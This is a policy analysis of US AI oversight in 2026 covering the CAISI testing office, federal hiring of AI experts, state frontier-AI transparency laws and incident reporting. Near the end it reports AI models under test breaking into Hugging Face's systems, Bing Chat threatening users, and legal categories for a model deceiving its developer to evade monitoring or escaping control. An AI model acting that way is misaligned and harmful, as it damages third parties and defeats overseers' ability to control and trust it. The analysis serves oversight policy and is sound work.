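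According to Budd, the order directed the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability, and left the NSA's director to decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. CAISI's halt therefore came while other agencies were taking over part of its subject area.

Outsiders have a harder time telling whether officials used CAISI's findings. Transformer reports that the office seems to have tested Anthropic's newest models days before the government imposed export controls on them in June, but that its results appeared to have little effect. The decision came out of a struggle among people close to the president, including David Sacks and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. CAISI also played only a marginal role when the administration delayed and then approved GPT-5.6. This account relies partly on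 anonymous sources, and a test result can change someone's mind in a meeting that no journalist hears about. There would be better evidence if any official who restricts or clears a model had to state in writing what the tests found and how the decision took account of it.

The White House's own remedy is to bring the testers closer. In October, Reuters reported that it planned to move three senior officials to the White House, citing poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had also been asked to report informally to a White House office. Supporters think the change could bring the testing office prominence and perhaps money. Critics fear that political staff could alter or bury findings that technology companies dislike. Both could happen, but outsiders would struggle to notice altered or buried findings as long as the assessments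 stay secret.

### The choices for Congress and the administration

CAISI only advises, but Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who have led the House's bipartisan work on AI, have proposed giving it some regulatory functions. Their draft Great American AI Act would have CAISI license private auditors, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to retain one. Developers would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. In July the two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed the bill as still in committee in September.

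Powers like these would make it harder to ignore a bad result, but they would also reduce support for the office. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an objection to the draft's "aggressive auditing regime". Companies may also be less open with testers who can punish them. Obernolte's separate bill on CAISI would instead keep evaluations voluntary and confidential and bar the government from using companies' disclosures for regulation, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Security and Innovation Act*. Britain's arrangement suggests a compromise, in which the testers inform regulators but remain separate from them.

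Lawmakers also disagree about where the office belongs. NIST has been known for impartial measurement for more than a century, which helps when a company disputes a result. But NIST is part of the Commerce Department, whose aim of promoting economic growth can conflict with reporting that a profitable model is dangerous. The draft act would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the department, while Obernolte's CAISI bill would only order a study of such a move. Transformer's sources said some lawmakers had considered the departments of Energy, War or State. Energy has national security expertise and supercomputing agreements with AI companies. The Department of War would probably be a poor choice if the office is to publish its results, and any move would take up a small staff's time.

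The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars and share the data with the public. The comparison works for most results, but publishing a working attack on a model's safeguards would help criminals in a way that a crash report doesn't. An office could publish which version it tested, what the tests covered and the overall result, and hold back the attack until the developer has fixed the flaw. Budd's phrase "to the extent possible" is too loose, because an official could decide that nothing was possible. A fixed deadline for publishing results, with a classified version for Congress, would be harder to evade.

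No statute establishes CAISI, so an administration can rename it, redirect it or close it. Obernolte's bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would establish it in law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Before approving the bill, the House Science Committee added standards for AI agents and a duty to assess how autonomous AI research is becoming. Another reason Obernolte's $100 million amendment failed, according to Transformer's sources, is that a procedural rule capped the authorisation at $20 million.

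A statute would protect the office's existence and might make recruiting easier, but it would not by itself have prevented the failures of 2026, since CAISI existed throughout. The draft Great American AI Act would have the commerce secretary appoint the director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), so the White House could probably have removed Burns anyway. The confidentiality rules in Obernolte's bill might give officials a new reason to withhold assessments. If Congress wants the office to publish and to be heard, it has to write those duties into the law.

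Both bills lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. Democrats then take the majority. Dille (2026) reports in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that the industry coalition Chamber of Progress wants more attention to consumer protection. The CAISI bill has a good chance of being reintroduced, since Democrats on the committee voted for it too and one of them, Valerie Foushee, was an original sponsor.

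## How to hire technical staff into government

A testing office with money and a legal basis would still need people who understand AI models, and most of those people work for the companies that build the models. Hardly anyone in American politics openly argues that the government should employ fewer AI experts. Bipartisan groups in both houses of Congress have asked for more, as Frazier notes in *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (2025). President Biden ran a hiring drive, and President Trump started another.

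Hiring technical staff is easier to justify as a no-regret measure than most others, because an engineer who can tell that an AI product doesn't work will save an agency money even if no model ever becomes dangerous. The obstacle is the rules that slow hiring. They exist to help veterans, prevent favouritism, protect secrets and stop officials from enriching themselves, and each of those aims has more supporters than fast hiring does.

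### From vacancy to first day

Most federal jobs belong to the competitive service, in which agencies must rank applicants by a fixed procedure. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) can let an agency skip most of that procedure if there is a severe shortage of candidates or a critical hiring need. OPM has allowed this "direct hire" for technical AI jobs through 2028, according to Mahmood's brief for the AFPI. Agencies can also use the excepted service, whose jobs are generally exempt from the normal procedure, or borrow staff from universities and nonprofits and share the cost with them.

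Agencies already have legal ways to hire AI experts quickly. Mahmood thinks attracting good candidates is now harder than selecting them. These shortcuts also carry a risk, because the slow procedure guarded against favouritism, and without it a manager could hire a friend or a political ally. Having specialists interview every candidate would keep some of that protection.

Criticising the hiring rules can also be risky. Pete Waterman runs FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use. In August 2026 he wrote on LinkedIn that the legal preference for veterans had made it hard to hire technologists. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reports that he was put on leave for a time because of the post.

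Staff who will handle classified information need a security clearance, which requires an investigation of their past and is generally open only to US citizens. That excludes many of the people who build American AI. Testers don't need a clearance for the unclassified evaluations that NIST's CAISI leads, but they do for the government's classified tests of AI models' hacking ability. An agency that expects to need cleared testers should start the investigations before an emergency.

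Conflict-of-interest rules are especially costly for people from AI companies. Officials generally can't work on matters that affect their own finances, so a new recruit may have to sell most of their shares in a former employer. If the company's value is rising fast, the recruit could lose more by selling than from the lower government salary.

Like Winter and Bullock, Mahmood proposes a part-time reserve. Its members would work for the government for up to 130 days a year. He suggests that Congress give the Pentagon $100 million to pay them and process their security clearances. A reserve would make recruitment easier, but the conflict of interest would remain. Someone still on OpenAI's payroll would be a poor choice to test OpenAI's models, or Anthropic's. Reservists from universities, or from companies that don't compete with the developer, would be less of a problem.

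### What the government pays

| | Dollars per year |
|---|---|
| Top salary on the ordinary federal scale, Washington, 2025 | 195,200 |
| Normal limit on total pay, including bonuses | 250,600 |
| Full cost of one technical employee in IFP's estimate | about 350,000 |
| Median software engineer at a leading AI company | over 500,000 |

An agency can offer a bonus of 25% of salary, or 50% with OPM's approval. But the limit on total pay restricts the bonus to about 28% for someone on the top salary. OPM can lift the limit for a few jobs through critical position pay. Above the median, companies offer far more than a government could match. Mahmood cites a report that Meta offered as much as $1.5 billion to recruits for its superintelligence team.

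IFP uses $195,200 as the midpoint salary for CAISI's technical staff, so it assumes that some would earn more than the ordinary pay scale allows. It expects senior researchers and team leaders to need special pay categories. IFP then multiplies the salary by 1.8 to get the full cost, which is roughly the ratio of NIST's internal operating costs to its salaries.

Raising the pay of the nearly 150 people in IFP's equipped version of CAISI from $195,200 to $500,000 each, in line with company salaries, would cost about $45 million a year before overheads. That is several times the office's present budget, but little for a government that spends trillions. A larger obstacle than the cost is that the staff would earn twice as much as the cabinet secretary they work for.

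### How Britain and the EU recruit

The British testing body has built its larger staff without matching the companies' pay. In 2025 it advertised research jobs at £65,000 to £145,000 a year. The top figure was worth roughly $190,000, slightly less than the top of the ordinary American government pay scale. About half of that £145,000 was a technical allowance on top of a civil service salary, which let the body pay specialists more without changing the pay of everyone else in their grade.

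Britain's larger budget lets it create more posts, and AI salaries are lower in London than in San Francisco. The work probably attracts people too, since a researcher who joins UK AISI can test unreleased models alongside former staff of the companies that built them. Mahmood notes that many top researchers choose an employer for its mission, and he thinks technologists have long seen the federal government as slow and unprestigious. In 2018, government technology specialists over 60 outnumbered those under 30 by four to one.

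When the European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, and the office had over 125 the following year. That total includes lawyers, economists and administrators, so it isn't comparable with UK AISI's count of technical staff.

### Hiring drives and cuts

Biden's hiring drive, the AI Talent Surge, began in late 2023. By October 2024 it had brought in 250 AI practitioners, by the White House's count, and the task force in charge planned to hire more than 500 between September 2024 and September 2025. Then Trump took office and began to shrink the federal workforce.

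Frazier reported that in February 2025 the administration planned to dismiss 497 NIST employees who were still on probation. Probation usually lasts a year, and employees are much easier to dismiss during it. Most of the testing office's staff were on probation because the office was new, according to Fortune (2025). Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, also left that February, a year after her appointment (Insurance Journal, 2025).

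Frazier exaggerates in treating the planned dismissals as the loss of nearly 500 AI experts. The total covered probationary staff throughout NIST, including people working on subsidies for chip factories. It also counted planned dismissals rather than actual departures, and the testing office survived. But targeting probationary staff was a bad way to make cuts for a government that wanted AI expertise, because it singled out the most recent recruits. Anyone building a new office should expect its staff to be similarly vulnerable in the first year and try to recruit some people who already have permanent federal status.

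By 2026 the administration was recruiting again. Newhouse's *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook* (2026) reports that OPM's director, Scott Kupor, was recommending methods the Biden administration had also used, such as job postings shared by several agencies. In August, OPM told agencies to make technology recruiting central to their staffing plans and set a goal that at least 33% of hires from outside government be early in their careers (Newhouse, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*, 2026).

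The main new programme is the US Tech Force, which places early-career technologists in agencies for up to two years. OPM handles the applications centrally, and the agencies pay the salaries.

| Date | Progress of the first Tech Force cohort |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | OPM announces the programme, with a goal of 1,000 people |
| First month | More than 35,000 people express interest |
| April 2026 | OPM begins offering candidates to agencies |
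| May 2026 | About 200 hired, 10 of them at work |
| June 2026 | About 60 at work |
| November 2026 | About 500 at work |

Tech Force had plenty of applicants. The delay came between the application and the first day at work, and in May about 95% of the people hired had not yet started. The Energy Department's chief information officer, Dawn Zimmer, complained in June that onboarding took a long time even when Tech Force had supplied the candidate. Kupor says the programme is "going really well", and an OPM spokesperson told FedScoop that it would reach its goal. The pace has improved since June. Even so, only ten engineers had started five months after the programme was announced, and a government that waited for a dangerous model to appear before launching a similar programme could face the same delay.

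Tech Force also meets only part of CAISI's needs. Large agencies are due to get teams of 30 to 40 people, many of whom will work on ordinary software. Testing a frontier model requires people who have worked on such models for years, few of whom are early in their careers.

It is too early to know how many Tech Force recruits will stay, because the first two-year terms don't end until 2028. For Biden's drive, the White House counted only the people hired, not how many remained after the cuts. One mildly encouraging sign is that the US Digital Corps, an older fellowship for early-career technologists, graduated its largest class in July 2026, as Robles reported in *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* (2026). That shows a fellowship can outlast a change of president, but not that its fellows will make careers in government. An agency that relies on two-year terms must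 replace half its technical staff every year, and it needs permanent staff to train the newcomers.

### The removal of Collin Burns

Hiring can fail for reasons other than pay or paperwork, as it did in the most prominent case of 2026. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher previously at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run CAISI. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) summarises a Washington Post report, based on anonymous sources, that he started on a Monday and the White House forced him out that Thursday. Officials were reportedly worried about his time at Anthropic, and some senior White House figures had not known that the department had selected him.

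Anthropic was then fighting with the administration. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its AI without restrictions, and the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a "supply chain risk". The Commerce Department gave a blander account to the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. According to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction while he was still being onboarded. The two accounts differ over who made the decision. The department gave no reason for it, and the feud with Anthropic is the most likely one.

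Burns had complied with the ethics rules for his position. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, wrote that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country, and that his country had rewarded him with "a punch in the face". Ball had worked for this administration, so his anger is hard to dismiss as partisan. Selling shares removes a hire's financial interest in a former employer but doesn't change the fact that they worked there.

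His successor, Chris Fall, seemed a safer choice because he had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop*, 2026), although the department's statement in April had simply called him the next director. In a letter to the commerce secretary, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote that the White House had reportedly ousted both men and asked why. There is good evidence that it ousted Burns, but little that it ousted Fall.

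Burns's removal also affects other potential recruits. Any researcher thinking of leaving an AI company now has to consider that they might sell their shares, move to Washington and be unemployed within a week. The administration could reduce that risk with little effort by getting the White House's agreement before a candidate resigns or sells anything. It could also offer compensation to anyone it removes for a reason it already knew about.

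Jobs below the director seem safer than the director's own. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, has remained CAISI's head of AI safety under Trump, according to Transformer. If most of an office's experts work below the director, the office can keep testing models after the director leaves, as CAISI did.

### Whether staff bring their old loyalties with them

Removing Burns may have been clumsy, but the worry behind it is reasonable. Only a few companies develop frontier models, and the people who know most about these models have usually worked for one of them. A tester might go easy on a former employer, perhaps hoping to return, or be too hard on its rivals. Someone from an AI safety group who has spent years warning of catastrophe may choose tests that are likely to show danger and read ambiguous results as alarming. When the Biden administration was preparing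 to appoint Christiano in 2024, some NIST employees reportedly objected to his ties to effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money and effort into preventing AI catastrophe.

Some conservatives were similarly suspicious of the whole office. When Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it in 2025, he said that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". Frazier expected supporters of that year's cuts to argue that removing more risk-averse staff would speed up American AI. He replied that NIST staff make recommendations and carry out policies that others choose, but don't set the country's AI priorities.

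Frazier is right about testers' formal powers, but testers also decide which dangers to look for, how hard to push a model and what score to call worrying. Those choices can affect policy even if the testers never recommend one. Jim Secreto, a Commerce Department official under Biden, made a better argument when he told Axios (2025) that a new administration is best served by keeping its technical, nonpartisan staff even if it wants a different policy. Officials need competent tests whether they want to show that fears of AI are exaggerated or to confirm them.

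Federal ethics rules already deal with part of the problem. Officials should normally stay out of specific matters involving a company they worked for in the past year, unless their agency authorises them to take part. For Burns, that could have meant leaving decisions about Anthropic's models to a deputy. The rule works less well in a small team, where the only person who understands a company's systems may be the one who must step aside. Hiring from several companies and from universities makes this less likely.

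IFP supports a bill to create a NIST Foundation, a nonprofit through which companies and philanthropists could pay for fellowships, among other things. This would get around the limits of the federal budget, but critics could easily attack a tester whose fellowship was funded by an AI company or a safety charity. The foundation could pool donations so that no donor chose or paid a particular fellow.

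No hiring rule can find an AI expert who has no opinion about AI, but an office can make its staff's opinions matter less. Before a test, a tester who expects danger and one who doubts it could agree in writing on what result would change each of their minds. The office could then publish the method and the result so that outsiders can check for bias. A good record also helps. Two months after Burns's removal, Senator Budd praised the office's "informed experts" in the *CAISI Letter* (2026) and asked the White House to let them publish. The halt in publication had taken away the experts' best defence against the charge of bias.

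## How to write transparency duties for developers

In June 2026, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, but the public could still get test results from the developers. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks and what they find. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in January 2027, and the European Union's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The state laws let a company release any model as long as it explains how it judged the risk. How much the public learns depends heavily on how the laws are worded.

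### Whom to cover

All three state laws define a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers must produce the full set of documents. Smaller developers have to publish only a short report for each new model, with basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses.

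A company with $10 billion in revenue whose largest model was trained with half that much computing power would have no duties under any of the three laws. The EU's AI Act would cover it, since the Act by default treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing "systemic risk".

California's Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected to the revenue test. In a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, they argued that small firms can build risky models too, and gave DeepSeek as an example. The experts who advised the governor had made the same point. Both are right that the danger depends on the model, not the company's income. But a revenue test spares start-ups the cost of the longer documents, and a bill that fully covered start-ups would probably have had more opponents.

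Any threshold will go out of date. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general change the definitions. Under the final law, California's Department of Technology recommends changes every year and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. New York gave rulemaking authority to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

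### What to publish and what to file in private

A large developer has to publish a framework that covers all its frontier models. It describes how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does in that case, how it protects the model's weights from theft and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. With each new model, the developer also has to publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. The "system card" that companies often publish with a new model can serve as this report.

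None of the states sets a safety standard that developers must meet. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, so a developer might comply by describing a minimal approach. New York's law, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic. That wording makes a vague answer harder to defend, though the law doesn't define "detail".

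The duties concern only catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes control. The duties do not cover discrimination in hiring or the training data that Bender and Gebru wanted companies to disclose. But the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) notes that another state law already requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data. A state can therefore meet the demands of different critics in separate laws.

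Companies may redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. The business groups wanted to leave such material out without justifying each redaction. The explanation is worth requiring because without it a reader can't tell a brief assessment from a thorough one that has been mostly redacted.

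Some of the most important information concerns models that nobody outside the company can use yet. Large developers must send state officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California, a developer can choose a different "reasonable schedule" just by notifying the state in writing, while in New York the office has to agree. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made these assessments public. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, AI 2027 raises concerns about rapid progress in secret. Keeping the assessments confidential weakens the law on this point, although at least someone outside the company is now informed.

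### Who checks, and what a violation costs

California's SB 53 requires no outside check on developers. The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks the law but first has to find out, perhaps from a whistleblower. The law protects only whistleblowers who are employees and work on the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier version also covered contractors, but legislators removed them, so outside testers are not protected.

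Illinois goes further with SB 315, which DLA Piper (2026) describes as the only AI law in the country that requires third-party audits. Large developers will have to commission these audits every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the starting date as 1 January 2028. The law had support from both parties, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*.

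The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier text of the bill, sets out how an audit would work. A developer can't hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and it can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer can require that they stay on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

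The main weakness is that the auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework, which may be poor. A developer could pass by promising a single quick test of whether its AI system helps with bioweapons, and then running it. The joint essay in Asterisk called for auditors to evaluate the AI systems themselves. The company also chooses and pays its auditor, who may want to be hired again the next year. Federal licensing of auditors, as in the draft Great American AI Act, would address part of this, and Virginia has told its officials to study a similar scheme.

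The fines are small. California's maximum for one violation would be 0.2% of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and the largest developers would barely notice it. Legislators had proposed higher maximums, $10 million in an earlier version of SB 53 and $30 million for repeat violations in New York's original bill, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, links the softening in New York to pressure from the technology industry. Bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent than any of these fines.

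New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a statement of who owns them and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. New York's act bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current statement. That resembles a licence, but the penalty for failing to file is only $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*.

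| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Law | Law | Law | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act |
| Threshold for full duties | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | Same | Same | 10²⁵ operations by default |
| Signed or published | September 2025 | December 2025; final version March 2026 | July 2026 | July 2025 |
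| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 | AI Act duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Public documents | Framework, report on each model | Same | Same, plus audit report | Summaries, where needed to reduce risk |
| For government only | Summaries of risk from internal use | Same | Same | Full framework and model reports |
| Outside check | None required | State office, but no audits | Annual independent audit | EU AI Office; outside evaluators, with exceptions |
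| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU can fine developers for breaking the AI Act, but not for breaking its code of practice, which is voluntary. European rules give officials more information than American rules do, but may give the public less. This approach suits a government with staff who can read the reports. A government with few AI experts gets more from requiring publication, because outside researchers can help read them.

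### How SB 53 passed after the veto of SB 1047

SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener also wrote, would have restricted development directly. Developers would have needed the ability to shut a dangerous model down completely, and they could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill also provided for a new state board, third-party audits, and fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, or 30% for repeat offences.

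Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that rules for only the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, and that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about where AI was heading, but he agreed with Senator Scott Wiener, who had introduced the bill, that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

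A few weeks later, Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had taken opposite sides on SB 1047, published a joint proposal in Time magazine. Ball had opposed the bill, while Kokotajlo had criticised OpenAI, his former employer, for opposing it. They wanted developers to announce when a model still in development first showed a major new ability. They also wanted developers to publish the goals and rules they train their models to follow, and to explain why they think the models are safe. Finally, they asked for whistleblower protection. SB 53 has weaker versions of the safety explanations and whistleblower protection, but neither of the other two measures. Ball and Kokotajlo could agree on disclosure because it didn't commit either of them to a position on what the government should do next.

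Newsom had asked three academics and policy experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) resulted from that request and appeared that June. It took no position on any bill but recommended "trust but verify", in which companies disclose their practices and others can check them. The next month, Wiener amended SB 53 to add transparency duties along these lines, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

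Legislators narrowed the bill again to meet objections. They dropped the audits planned for 2030, cut the maximum fine and took away the attorney general's power to change the definitions. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and barred cities and counties from making their own rules for frontier models.

The committee's analysis lists more than 50 supporters, including AI safety groups, trade unions, children's advocates and the University of California. Anthropic is the only frontier developer on either side. Five organisations opposed the bill outright, including the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. Four more, including the Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless legislators amended it further. The committee warned that some of these positions might be out of date because the last amendments were only days old.

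The Senate passed an early version 37 to 0 before Wiener added the transparency duties. It approved the final bill 29 to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September, saying that the state could protect its communities while the AI industry continued to thrive (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

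The list of supporters is poor evidence that capability skeptics accept the law, because many supporters were already worried about AI. Newsom's signature is better evidence, at least about people who want proof before they regulate. He rejected one bill partly for lack of evidence and signed another a year later. The biggest change was that the new bill no longer let the state stop a release.

The business groups still objected to a possible $1 million fine for a paperwork error and asked for 60 days to correct violations. Legislators could easily have met this complaint. A law could allow 60 days to correct late or incomplete documents and still punish false statements immediately.

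### Whether evidence should come before rules

Newsom's demand for evidence was part of a wider argument. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that scientific understanding should inform AI policy, and that governments should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal" policies. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replied that governments may never get that evidence if they insist on having it before they act.

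Evidence of AI's dangers is limited partly because companies decide what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Companies also have a reason not to write dangers down. Casper and his co-authors quote legal advice that an engineer's email about a design flaw may later help someone sue the company. Other effects of AI are hard to measure in a laboratory, and there is no data on an unprecedented accident before it happens.

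They therefore distinguish between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive, while requiring a nutrition label is process. Not knowing whether an ingredient is harmful may be a reason to delay a ban, but not to delay the label, because the label helps people find out.

Their paper lists 15 process measures that governments could adopt without waiting. SB 53 covers about half of them at least in part, including risk assessments, security measures and whistleblower protections. It doesn't require developers to report how much computing power they use or how they would shut a model down.

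Casper and colleagues also point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation, and that five of the 17 authors they were answering had not disclosed ties to industry. The criticism about disclosure is fair, but it doesn't show that the argument was wrong, and a demand for evidence can be sincere even if it also suits a company.

Their case is weakest on cost. They argue that if a crude threshold catches the wrong company, the harm is some unnecessary paperwork, which is negligible next to the risks AI poses to society. Capability skeptics doubt those risks, so the comparison won't persuade them. Under the IPCC's rule of not counting the disputed benefit, a transparency duty has to be useful even if no catastrophe is coming. SB 53 does rather badly on this test, requiring none of the technical details that Marcus wanted about OpenAI's mathematics.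 As written, it is closer to low-regret than no-regret. Requiring error rates for a model's main intended uses would bring it closer to no-regret, because hospitals and banks could use them when choosing a product.

The two sides of this dispute hold fairly similar views. Bommasani and colleagues count modelling, history and prediction as evidence, along with past harms, and they recommend policies that generate more evidence. They favour disclosure by companies, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, all of which are on the list of 15. Casper and his co-authors accept in turn that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone restrictions.

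They still disagree about when there is enough evidence to act. In 2024 Bommasani's group proposed a blueprint of policy responses to different conditions, which Casper and his co-authors considered too vague to use. A more precise blueprint would specify in advance which test result would justify a particular restriction. Without that, companies could publish reports for years while each side read them as support for what it already believed.

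### The first year of disclosures and their weak points

Because a system card counts as a transparency report, many of the disclosures under SB 53 look like what leading developers were already publishing. For instance, developers list the vulnerabilities UK AISI found in more detail than the law requires, so SB 53 can't be the only reason for these disclosures.

In its letter supporting the bill, Anthropic wrote that it and many other frontier developers already followed such practices. It wanted a law because competition might tempt companies to disclose less. If so, the law's main benefit is preventing that decline, and this effect is hard to observe. California's first official reviews are due by 1 January 2027. They will cover incidents, whistleblower reports and possible changes to the definitions, but the law doesn't require anyone to judge whether the frameworks are good.

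Developers' existing practices should also keep the cost of compliance down. For a developer that already publishes system cards, the new expenses are mainly the private summaries, lawyers, and, where they apply, auditors and state fees. Lawyers matter more than before because breaking a published promise can now lead to a fine. In the parts of their letter that the committee quotes, the business groups call the quarterly reports unnecessary and the fines excessive, but they do not estimate the cost of complying. The states could establish that cost by asking developers to report what they spend on compliance.

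The same penalty gives companies a reason to promise less, because a promise of "appropriate" testing is much harder to break than a commitment to a precise test. The committee noted that system cards already varied widely in depth, which can make some models look safer than others merely because their developers wrote more. New York's legislature declared that disclosures should be "standardized", but the act leaves most of the content to each company. The state's new office could use its rulemaking authority to require a minimum set of results in every report.

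Developers can also weaken a framework after publishing it. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. SB 53 doesn't forbid this, but it requires a company to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it. A developer could therefore drop a safeguard, release a model and explain the change weeks later. New York and Illinois copied the 30-day deadline. Requiring notice before the change takes effect would place almost no burden on an honest company and would give outsiders time to object before the model was in use.

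## How to set up incident reporting, and how it fared in 2026

A framework or a system card describes what a developer expects from a model, and the developer can be wrong. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI told the public and the EU's AI Office about the break-in. California's SB 53 had been in force for more than six months, but it arguably didn't require OpenAI to report it to the state.

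### The parts of a reporting system

An incident-reporting law has to specify what counts as an incident, who must report it and how quickly, what the report must contain, who receives it, who may investigate, and who else learns of it.

| | California SB 53 | EU AI Act, guidelines and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Four categories, three of which require injury, death or catastrophe | Four kinds of serious harm, plus serious cybersecurity breaches |
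| Who reports | Frontier developers | Developers of models with systemic risk |
| How fast | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| What the report says | Date, why it qualifies, whether it involved internal use, a short description | "Relevant information", for which the Commission has a template |
| Who receives it | The governor's Office of Emergency Services | The AI Office |
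| Who may investigate | State agencies, under their general powers | The AI Office, which can demand information and evaluate models |
| Who else learns of it | State and federal officials; the public gets an annual summary | American officials, if there is a confidentiality agreement |

The definition matters most, because none of the other rules apply to an event that doesn't count. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. It has four categories:

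- Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true, with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during a test designed to bring it out doesn't count.

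A foreign government could steal the weights of the world's most capable model, and the developer would often not have to report the theft.

The EU's AI Act calls an incident serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
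- serious harm to property or the environment.

Legislators wrote this list for AI systems with a specific purpose. They added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT came out but never adapted the definition, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*.

Deadlines vary widely. California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident, but they must tell law enforcement within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to the California Assembly's analysis. New York's law will allow 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The EU's code of practice allows two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A breach probably gets less time than a death because it may still be spreading.

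A short reporting deadline can take engineers away from stopping the problem. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice at first and a full report once the danger has passed.

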